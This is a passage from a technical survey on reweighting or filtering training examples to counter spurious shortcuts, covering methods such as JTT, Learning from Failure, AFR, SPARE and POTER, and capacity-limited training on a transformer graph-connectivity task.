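Wang and colleagues keep all the data and change the loss. They argue that weights lose their effect because the usual losses fall exponentially as the margin grows. Their replacement falls more slowly:

$$\ell(m)=\frac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}}\quad\text{for } m\ge\beta$$

Below β, the loss can follow an ordinary curve such as the logistic loss. With α = β = 1, the loss on well-classified examples is 1/m. In the two-point example with w = 100, for any fixed slope a above 5.5, the best boundary is at (√w − 1)/(√w + 1), or 0.82. Gradient descent adjusts a and b together and settles on a boundary at 0.65. In both cases, the weight keeps its effect however large the scores become.

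At that final position, the ratio of the two margins is the cube root of w, so the effect of a weight is permanent but weaker than its size suggests. In their theoretical analysis of unbalanced classes, Wang and colleagues found that the weight should be close to the cube of the imbalance, so a ratio of 10 to 1 needs a weight of about 1,000.

They tested the loss on cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1, and on 2% of CelebA, where the smallest group had 33 images. They trained all networks beyond perfect training accuracy, without regularisation. The weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both datasets, by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy. Raising the weights to a higher power (1.5 for the animals, 2 for CelebA) helped further with the polynomial loss but hardly affected cross-entropy.

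When Wang and colleagues stopped training early, the polynomial loss kept a significant advantage only on the cats and dogs data. Cross-entropy on subsampled data was also competitive. The polynomial loss therefore seems most useful when training must continue until the network fits all the training data and discarding examples would be too harmful.

### Whether the problem persists in pretrained models

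Pretraining gives a network better initial features but doesn't prevent the problem. LaBonte and colleagues observed the collapse under class balancing, described earlier, in pretrained image networks and in BERT. Hill and colleagues found the same when they balanced by group. Worst-group accuracy fell steeply on CelebA and CivilComments with both resampling and upweighting, and on MultiNLI with upweighting.

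However, larger pretrained models are not necessarily worse. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that increasing model size never hurt worst-group accuracy under standard training, and that larger pretrained models consistently did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose large models did worse than small ones only when training used weights. LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only with a suitable form of class balancing.

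All these models are small compared with current language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about the larger ones. The number of passes over the training data is probably a better predictor of whether upweighting will lose its effect than the number of parameters, since a large model that trains briefly may never reach the stage at which example weights stop mattering.

Retraining only the last layer can avoid the problem, because that layer often has fewer parameters than there are examples and so cannot fit them all. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights in this setting. The problem returns when the held-out set is so small that the last layer can fit it perfectly, as in the Waterbirds example in the previous section.

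## Upweighting hard examples when the shortcut is not labelled

Group weights, group subsampling and Group DRO all need the shortcut attribute labelled on every training example. Often these labels don't exist, because labelling is expensive or nobody knows what the shortcut is. Several methods instead use the behaviour of a first network to guess which examples are conflicting. If that network has learned the shortcut and little else, it will mostly get aligned examples right and conflicting ones wrong, so its errors can be used in place of group labels. To get such a network, researchers stop training early, regularise strongly, or deliberately push the network towards easy patterns.

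Recall and precision measure the quality of the guess. Recall is the share of all conflicting examples that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are conflicting.

### Just Train Twice

The simplest version comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). It has three steps:

1. Train an identification model in the standard way, but only for T passes through the data.
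2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
3. Train a second model from the beginning, with the loss on the error set multiplied by λ:

$$L(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

In practice, each training pass includes λ copies of every example in E. The choice of T matters because a network that trains for too long fits everything and leaves E empty, while one that has barely trained makes errors of every kind. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 passes and lower outside that range. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, both with a strong ℓ2 penalty. Liu and colleagues chose these settings using a validation set with group labels, and a later section discusses this reliance on labels.

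### How precision and recall affect the mixture

Suppose that the identification model misclassifies 480 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, and that 216 of these are among the 240 conflicting ones. Recall is then 216/240, or 90%, and precision is 216/480, or 45%. With λ = 20, the effective conflict share becomes

$$\frac{216\times 20+24}{480\times 20+4{,}315}=\frac{4{,}344}{13{,}915}\approx 31\%$$

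The share has risen from 5% to 31%, even though more than half of the flagged images are false alarms. If the model had flagged exactly the 240 conflicting images, the same λ would have given 51%.

Raising λ further helps only up to a point. As λ grows, the flagged images come to dominate the loss, and the conflict share approaches the precision, 45%. Low recall also does harm, because JTT gives the conflicting images that the model missed less weight than standard training would. Here, the 24 missed images went from 0.5% of the total weight to less than 0.2%.

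### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels for Waterbirds to inspect the error set afterwards. The set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Their other figures imply that it contained only about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water, so recall over both conflicting groups was roughly one half and precision was about 46%. The table gives the set's approximate composition, calculated from the same figures.

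| Group | Share of training images | Share of error set | Share of weight with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 48% |

Over half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. The identification model probably got them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. But when Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, perhaps because waterbirds on water would then have had only about 6% of the weight. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the group proportions mattered much more than the particular images.

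Liu and colleagues also tried upweighting only the conflicting examples, which they identified from the true labels. This gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. Some of JTT's benefit therefore comes from balancing the classes.

On CivilComments, class balance seems to account for nearly all of JTT's gain. Toxic comments in every identity group were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and non-toxic ones were almost absent. The identification model had evidently labelled nearly everything non-toxic, so JTT upweighted the toxic class. Liu and colleagues note that plain label balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

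### Learning from Failure

JTT decides once which examples to upweight. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure* (LfF), instead train a biased network and a debiased one side by side, and recompute the weights at every step. With p for the probability that a network assigns to the correct label, each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and run both networks on it.
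2. Update the biased network with the generalised cross-entropy loss, $(1-p^{q})/q$, where q is 0.7.
3. Give each example a weight based on the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the biased network, $\ell_B$, and the debiased network, $\ell_D$:

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

4. Update the debiased network with the ordinary loss on each example multiplied by W.

The loss in step 2 makes the biased network concentrate on examples that are already easy for it. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, which is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. Training with ordinary cross-entropy lacks this factor, so hard examples would gradually draw the network towards the intended feature.

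For an aligned example, suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the debiased network gives it 0.8. The losses are 0.01 and 0.22, and W is 0.04. For a conflicting example with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5, the losses are 3.9 and 0.69, and W is 0.85, about 20 times as large. Nam and colleagues use a moving average of each example's losses to keep the weights from fluctuating too much.

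One test of LfF used training images of handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own colour, and measured accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated. When 0.5% of the training images showed a digit without its usual colour, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% with standard training to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, reached 59.7%. When the share was 5%, LfF raised accuracy by less, from 77.6% to 85.4%.

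The first network had to be deliberately biased for LfF to help. At a conflict share of 1%, accuracy was 50.3% with standard training and 74.0% with LfF, but only 49.9% when LfF's first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A network trained that way classified nearly half of the conflicting test images correctly, so its losses were a poor guide to which examples conflicted.

### Early clusters and held-out examples

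*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPARE, which finds examples that conflict with the shortcut by clustering the network's outputs rather than looking for its errors. It does this separately for each class, after one or two passes through the training data. A new network then trains on batches that draw more often from the smaller clusters. Clustering can pick out conflicting examples even when the network classifies them correctly. For example, the output for a waterbird on land may lean towards "waterbird" and still differ clearly from the outputs for waterbirds on water.

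Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) avoids the problem of when to stop. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network to convergence on 80% of the training data. It fits that part almost perfectly, but it still makes mistakes on conflicting examples in the other 20%. AFR then retrains only the last layer on this held-out part. An example with label $y_i$ and probability $p_i$ for the correct label gets a weight of

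$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 counts 52 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this gave the two conflicting groups 46% of the weight. A penalty on moving far from the original last layer reduces overfitting to the small held-out part.

The table shows worst-group test accuracy. The JTT, AFR and SPARE results come from the papers that introduced those methods, and the other rows come from Liu and colleagues. Only Group DRO used group labels for training.

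| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The reported improvements over standard training are probably overstated. JTT's lead on Waterbirds and CelebA would be only one or two points over the better-tuned standard training of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, described earlier.

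The methods also differ in training time. Qiu and colleagues found that, on average, AFR took 6% longer than standard training and 205% longer was needed for JTT, which trains two networks and repeats the flagged examples many times.

AFR's weaker result on CelebA suggests a limit on this kind of reweighting. The network does worst on blond men, but it also does fairly badly on blond women, who are far more numerous and so receive most of the added weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find weights that balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it failed. Retraining the last layer with weights from the true group labels reached 86%.

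### A signal that remains after convergence

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from the idea that a fully trained network uses a shared rule for examples that fit the shortcut but memorises each example that conflicts with it. Memorised predictions should change more easily when the image is altered, so Kumar blurs each training image and flags it if the network's prediction changes. The blur removes fine detail but keeps the coarse structure and colours. The method requires two predictions per image and doesn't require choosing when to stop training.

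On Waterbirds, the test flagged about 70% of the images in each of the two conflicting groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. It flagged 462 images, almost twice the number of conflicting images in the data. Of those flagged, 169 were conflicting, which gives a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained, sampling equally from the four resulting sets. By the reported counts, this raises the share of images that conflict with the shortcut to about 22%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

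Kumar concludes that recall matters more than precision, because upweighting an aligned image does little harm. That is plausible when the image has the right label, but the experiment didn't vary precision and recall separately. It also used only one dataset, one random seed and one blur strength, and didn't compare the method directly with JTT or SPARE. The result is promising evidence that fragility carries information about groups, but it doesn't yet show that this signal is better than the others.

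### Mislabelled examples

A false alarm does far more harm when its label is wrong. Suppose that 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random, and that the identification model has learned the background rule perfectly. Its predictions then disagree with the labels of 216 correctly labelled conflicting images and about 456 wrongly labelled aligned images. With λ = 20, the wrongly labelled images hold 52% of the total weight. Among images of landbirds on land, the most common kind, those labelled "waterbird" hold 69% of the weight, so the second model learns to misclassify this group.

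*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage by deliberately flipping training labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
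| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

AFR and Group DRO both give more weight to examples with a high loss, and both lost most of their benefit, even though Group DRO had the true groups. Perturbation sensitivity probably has the same weakness, since a network has to memorise mislabelled images too.

One way to handle label noise is to correct the labels before upweighting. KNN-RAD compares each example with its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation and corrects labels that differ from theirs. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) also develops this approach. It works best when errors are spread evenly. When Jo and colleagues confined the flipped labels to the two conflicting groups and raised the noise rate there from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group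 accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most labels in those groups are wrong, so the labels of an example's neighbours are likely to be wrong too.

POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues propose, doesn't use the loss to find conflicting examples. It favours training examples that resemble known conflicting ones:

1. Take the conflicting examples from a validation set with correct class and group labels. This is the reference set.
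2. Describe every image by its features in a network pretrained on other data. Moving weight from a training image to a reference image costs the squared distance between their features, and moves between different labels are forbidden.
3. Find the cheapest plan for moving all the training weight onto the reference set, a calculation known as optimal transport. It also yields a number $f_i$ for each training example, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight.
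4. Give each example a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal, and train once in the ordinary way.

POTER compares a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land. If the features capture the bird as well as the background, the image is far from all those waterbirds and gets a low weight. Without added noise, POTER gave waterbirds on land an average weight of 10.2 and landbirds on land 0.31, which works out to a conflict share of about 36%. When the noise was confined to the conflicting groups, POTER still reached 78.3% at a noise rate of 60%.

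This robustness depends on clean data from another source. The reference images come from the Waterbirds validation set, which has more than twice as many conflicting images as the training set. Someone must already know the shortcut to pick them out. The main comparison under noise also leaves out the obvious alternative of retraining the last layer directly on those clean images.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) makes a similar trade-off. It weights examples by their estimated effect on the loss on a clean, group-labelled set. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other held-out labels were wrong. The paper recommends spending a limited budget on the quality of the small labelled set.

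### Ambiguous and difficult examples

Correctly labelled examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. A bird may be half hidden, a sentence pair may allow two readings, or the example may be beyond what the architecture can solve, which the next section covers. Such examples can greatly dilute the error set. On MultiNLI, JTT's error set held roughly 30% of the training data, but only 2.2% of that set belonged to the worst group, compared with 1.0% of the full training data. JTT still improved worst-group accuracy by about 5 points, much less than on the image datasets.

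Difficult examples seem to cause more trouble when a method keeps updating which examples it upweights. Liu and colleagues compared JTT with a method that always trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. That method reached 75.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and at some points in training it upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. They then made JTT itself recompute the error set from the second model's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes but 77.1% with one every 10, probably because the second model stops relying on the shortcut as it trains, so its remaining errors are a poor guide to which examples conflict with the shortcut.

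That is a reason to decide early in training which examples to flag, while the model's errors still reflect the shortcut. Flagging early doesn't separate the ambiguous examples from the conflicting ones, so a person has to look at a sample of the flagged examples to tell them apart.

### When the shortcut is not learned first

All the methods that rely on early errors assume that the network learns the shortcut before the intended feature. Nam and colleagues tested the opposite case by swapping the roles in their coloured digits, making colour the label and the digit the potential shortcut. The network learned colour easily and reached 99.97% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, so the correlation did no harm. The losses on aligned and conflicting examples were almost indistinguishable throughout training. In such a case, errors can't identify the conflicting examples,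 and upweighting the misclassified examples would only emphasise whatever else was hard.

In the theory behind SPARE, as in Fazla and Hashemi's condition described earlier, a shortcut's early influence depends on its strength and on how rarely examples contradict it. If this influence is small compared with the noise in the data, the clusters overlap. A weak shortcut may therefore be hard to detect early but still affect the final network.

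These methods need not harm performance when the data contains no shortcut. With λ = 1, JTT is the same as standard training, and Qiu and colleagues report that AFR did not reduce performance on data without known shortcuts. A dataset with several shortcuts poses a greater risk, because the first network's errors mostly reveal the shortcut it learned first.

In UrbanCars, a benchmark of city and country cars, both the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, can serve as shortcuts. Yang and colleagues measured how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both of these cues conflicted with the label.

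| Method and length of first training | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, two passes | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Training JTT's first-stage model for one more pass over the data changed which shortcut JTT failed to remove. Yang and colleagues explain that JTT flags too few of the examples that conflict with the shortcut and has to upweight them heavily, which strengthens any second correlation among them. SPARE finds more of these examples, so it can use milder weights.

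SPARE's clusters can also help a person discover the shortcut. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues inspected the clusters from a few early training passes and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and mistook many frogs for insects. Resampling by cluster raised accuracy on the rarer group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. They had to label the backgrounds of the insect and frog pictures by hand to measure these accuracies.

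## Keeping training examples within the model's capacity

Some examples are hard because the network cannot compute the answer, whatever its weights. Upweighting them can strengthen a shortcut, because the shortcut may be the only way to lower the loss on them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using a task for which they could calculate exactly which examples a transformer of a given depth can solve. When they trained only on examples within that limit, the models learned the intended algorithm much more reliably.

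### The connectivity task

The input is a graph, a set of n nodes with edges between some of them. For every pair of nodes, the model has to predict whether a path connects them. It receives the graph as an n × n adjacency matrix A, where the entry for two nodes is 1 if they share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise.

The entry of $A^k$ for nodes i and j counts the walks of k steps from i to j, where a step may also stay in place. This count is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. The intended solution is therefore to compute a high enough power of A, which solves the task for any graph.

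The shortcut uses a node's degree, the number of edges it has. In random graphs, two nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected piece, so predicting that they are connected is usually right. The rule fails on two separate cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other) because all their nodes have high degrees, but no path leads from one clique to the other.

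Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random 20-node graphs, in which each possible edge had a probability of 0.08. They counted a graph as correct only if the model got every pair of nodes right. Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs but nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. Neither a wide search over training settings nor extra layers solved the problem.

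### Why L layers reach a distance of 3^L

To find out whether the architecture was to blame, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified model called the disentangled transformer. Each of its layers appends its output to the previous state instead of adding the two together, which makes the computation easier to trace. The state starts as $h_0=[I, A]$, where I is the identity matrix, and layer ℓ computes

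$$h_\ell=\left[h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1}W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\right)h_{\ell-1}\right]$$

Here $W_\ell$ holds the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end, the model adds all the n × n blocks of the state and predicts that a pair is connected if its score is positive.

If W is simply the identity matrix, a one-layer model outputs

$$I+A+\tfrac{1}{n}\left(I+A+A^2+A^3\right)$$

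One layer reaches at most $A^3$ because it multiplies three copies of the state. A second layer starts from $A^3$ and reaches $A^9$, and L layers reach $A^{3^L}$.

For the five-node path 1–2–3–4–5, the first row of $A^3$ is (4, 5, 3, 1, 0). The one-layer model therefore gives a positive score to the pair (1, 4), three edges apart, but zero to the pair (1, 5), four edges apart. A two-layer model can solve this path because it can connect nodes up to nine edges apart.

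The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. Ye and colleagues proved that some setting of the weights solves every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$, and that no setting of non-negative weights solves every graph with a diameter of $3^L+1$. The capacity is therefore 3 for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three. The second half of the proof assumes graphs with enough nodes (at least 23 for two layers) and considers two cases:

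- Some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes in some graph. Only a limited number of nodes and edges cause this error, so one can copy them into a new graph and arrange the remaining nodes in a path of $3^L+1$ edges. The model makes the same error on the new graph.
- No layer ever makes such an error. Information can then travel at most three times as far with each layer, and the model misses the connection between the two ends of that path.

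Trained models had the same limits. A two-layer model on 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and a three-layer model on 64-node graphs was at least 99% accurate up to 27 edges. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. Ye and colleagues didn't force the weights to be non-negative in these runs. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

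The two ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, a distance the two-layer transformer could have handled. It must therefore have failed the test because of what it learned from the random graphs.

### The algorithmic and heuristic channels

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should change nothing except the order of the answers. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer respects this symmetry and has non-negative weights, each n × n block of weights is a multiple of the identity matrix plus a multiple of a matrix filled with ones. The expression inside the ReLU then splits into two sums:

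$$\sum_{p,q}a_{pq}\,X_pX_q^{\top}+\sum_{p,q}b_{pq}\,u_pu_q^{\top}$$

$X_p$ is the p-th block of the state, $u_p$ lists the row sums of that block, and the numbers a and b come from the weights.

The first sum is the algorithmic channel. It multiplies blocks such as A by one another, which produces the matrix powers. On its own, it never links two nodes in separate pieces of a graph.

The second sum is the heuristic channel. In the first layer, the blocks are I and A. The row sums of I are all 1, and the row sums of A are the degrees d, with each node's link to itself included. The heuristic channel therefore contributes the following to the pair i, j:

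$$b_{11}+b_{12}d_j+b_{21}d_i+b_{22}d_id_j$$

This number grows with the two degrees and doesn't depend on whether a path exists. Models that started from random weights, with no symmetry imposed, came close to this two-channel form during training.

### How training graphs strengthen or weaken the heuristic

The loss in the theory converts a score z into a probability of being connected, $p=1-e^{-\alpha z}$, where α is a positive constant. Suppose that we increase the heuristic weights slightly, and that $D_{ij}$ is the resulting rise in the score of the pair i, j. The average loss then changes at the rate

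$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{unconnected}}D_{ij}-\sum_{\text{connected}}\frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\right]$$

If this is positive, training reduces the heuristic weights. The first sum is a penalty that comes only from disconnected graphs, because only they contain unconnected pairs. The second sum is a reward for raising the scores of connected pairs, and it shrinks as the model predicts those pairs better. The factor (1 − p)/p is 19 at p = 0.05 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

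For connected pairs within the model's capacity, the algorithmic channel soon raises p towards 1, and the reward for using the heuristic nearly disappears. The penalty from disconnected graphs then pushes the heuristic weights towards zero. If a connected pair is beyond capacity, the algorithmic channel contributes nothing, so p stays low unless the heuristic raises it. At p = 0.05, the reward from one such pair cancels the penalty from 19 unconnected pairs with the same D. The reward shrinks as the heuristic grows and raises p, and at p = 0.5 it cancels the penalty from only one unconnected pair. A few pairs beyond capacity may therefore support only a weak heuristic.

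The formula also explains why both channels grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps in a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs. Even easy pairs had low probabilities then, so they also strengthened the heuristic. The heuristic's share of the weights fell later.

The proof that training removes the heuristic rests on several assumptions:

- The graphs are random, with independent edges, and some of them are disconnected.
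- The weights are non-negative and have the two-channel form in every layer.
- Training minimises the loss above, averaged over all possible graphs instead of a finite sample.
- Training includes an ℓ2 penalty, and each step resets any negative weights to zero.
- Wherever training settles, the penalty from unconnected pairs is larger than the reward from connected ones.

The last assumption is the strongest. The formula makes it plausible for graphs within capacity, but Ye and colleagues don't derive it from the share of such graphs in the data. The proof also doesn't show that the algorithmic channel will cover every distance up to $3^L$, since removing the heuristic guarantees only that the model won't link unconnected nodes.

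### Training only on graphs within capacity

Ye and colleagues propose a remedy they call the data lever, which gives more weight to graphs within the model's capacity. In its strictest form, it discards every training graph with a diameter above $3^L$, regardless of the graph's loss.

In a one-layer model, whose capacity is 3, the filter raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights' energy (the sum of their squares) to nearly 100%, and the heuristic channel hardly grew. The filter also worked on the standard two-layer transformer. After training on 20-node random graphs with diameters of at most 9, the transformer generalised to the two-chain graphs that it had failed on before, and it improved on the two cliques.

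The limit can also be too low. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models on eight-node graphs with a maximum diameter of 2, 3 or 4 and tested them on pairs of separate chains:

| Maximum diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (below capacity) | learned | failed |
| 3 (at capacity) | learned | learned |
| 4 (above capacity) | struggled | struggled |

The best overall results came from limiting the distance between connected nodes in the training graphs to exactly the model's capacity. With a lower limit, the model learned to connect nodes only as far apart as those in its training graphs. With a higher limit, it used the heuristic for pairs that were too far apart for it to connect.

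A limit that is too low can introduce a new shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of recognising strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If training includes only strings of up to four characters, memorising "01" and "0011" fits the training data as well as counting does.

Adding layers raises a model's capacity, but the choice of training examples still matters, and excluding those beyond capacity isn't always enough. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27, which covers every 20-node graph because the diameter of such a graph is at most 19. Yet the deeper standard transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on unfiltered graphs failed on the chains and cliques. This is probably because random graphs of this size contain few long paths, so the models trained on few examples near their limit.

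### How many examples beyond capacity a model tolerates

In practice a filter may miss some examples, so Ye and colleagues also tested mixtures. They used stratified mixing, with graphs within capacity as one class and graphs beyond it as the other. They measured the amount of excess difficulty by the fraction of node pairs beyond capacity, averaged over the training graphs:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of connected pairs more than }3^L\text{ apart}}{n^2}\right]$$

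With a small ρ, the model still classified the two-chain test graphs perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel held more than roughly 90% of the weight energy. That figure describes the learned weights, so it doesn't mean that 10% of the training graphs can safely exceed capacity. Ye and colleagues infer that the model keeps relying on the algorithm when ρ is below some threshold, but their theory gives no formula for that threshold.

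The share of graphs beyond the model's capacity can differ greatly from the share of node pairs beyond it. For a one-layer model, these are pairs more than three edges apart. In an eight-node graph that is a single path, 20 of the 64 ordered pairs are beyond capacity, or 31%. In one with a five-node path and three isolated nodes, only 2 of the 64 are, or 3%. A training set with 1% of the first kind of graph has the same ρ as one with 10% of the second kind. If the reward formula is reliable, the share of pairs matters more than the share of graphs, so a filter should first remove the graphs with the most pairs beyond capacity.

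### Two meanings of "hard"

An example can be hard because the shortcut fails on it or because the model can't compute the answer. Error-based upweighting is meant for the first kind and leaving out hard graphs for the second, so the two methods need not conflict.

A graph of two separate four-node cliques is hard for a one-layer model that relies on degrees, because the degree rule gives the wrong answer for pairs of nodes in different cliques. The algorithmic channel can give the right answer for these pairs, so the graph is a conflicting example, and upweighting it weakens the heuristic.

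A path through eight nodes is hard in the second way. The algorithmic channel can't connect its two ends, but the heuristic channel raises the score of every pair, which is correct here because every pair in the graph is connected. The path therefore counts as an aligned example, even though its loss may be high. Upweighting it would lower the effective conflict share and strengthen the heuristic.

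A method based only on the model's errors can flag both graphs. For generated problems, a program can tell them apart by computing the diameter or another measure of difficulty. Natural data rarely comes with such a measure, but one can train the same architecture on only the suspect kind of example and test it on new examples of that kind, as Tu and colleagues did with HANS and PAWS. High test accuracy suggests that capacity isn't the obstacle, provided that the subset has no shortcut of its own. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because there may have been too few examples, or training may have failed to find a solution that the model could represent.

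### Problems within capacity can still contain shortcuts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that a model learned shortcuts even on a task well within its capacity. In each problem, the model is given some facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("if smart and cautious, sad") and must decide whether a given statement follows. The problems need at most six steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues wrote weights by hand that let the standard version of BERT solve every problem of up to ten steps, so a filter based on capacity would have removed no examples.

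Zhang and colleagues generated training problems in two ways. The first method drew facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements followed. The second assigned true or false to every statement and then drew facts and rules consistent with those answers. Both methods can produce any problem in the allowed range. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method and held some of them back for testing. BERT trained on problems from the first method scored 95.5% on new six-step problems of the same kind, but only 57.3% on six-step problems from the second. After training on both kinds, BERT still scored only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly modified version of the second method.

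One shortcut was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Among the problems from the first method with 80 rules, 92.7% had the answer "true". This cue follows from the logic, so it will appear in almost any dataset not designed to avoid it.

Zhang and colleagues removed the cue by discarding problems until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules, without changing how often each number of rules appeared. BERT's accuracy on six-step problems from the other method rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The number of rules therefore explained part of the failure, and other cues probably explained the rest.

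This kind of balancing quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a fraction p of the problems with a certain cue have the answer "true", where p is above one half. Half of the problems that remain must be "false", but only a fraction 1 − p of the generated ones are. To end up with as many problems as before, one has to generate

$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Combining cues pushes p closer to 1, as in this example from Zhang and colleagues:

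| Problems with | Answer is "true" | Times as many problems to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same rule length and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These are minimum figures, since other combinations may be even less balanced. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the data for the number of rules alone, they covered only problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data. This took 5.6 million generated problems and 20 hours on a 40-core machine. They conclude that removing all such cues together is infeasible.

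### Building balanced problems directly

Generated data can also be balanced without discarding examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) designed the problems so that several shortcuts don't work. Their graphs have one-way edges and no cycles. The model receives a start node and a goal node and has to name the next node on a path between them. The difficulty of a problem is its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

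In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 are extremely rare. Saparov and colleagues instead chose the lookahead L first, with equal probability for each value, and built a graph around it:

1. Make a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Attach one or more other chains of about the same length to the start, so that the model can't dismiss a wrong branch early.
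3. Add a chain that leads into the start. Without it, the start would be the only node with no incoming edge.
4. Add further nodes with random connections, because the nodes on the original branches would otherwise all have exactly one incoming edge. Nodes that already have many edges are more likely to receive new ones.
5. Renumber all the nodes at random, so that the numbers give nothing away.

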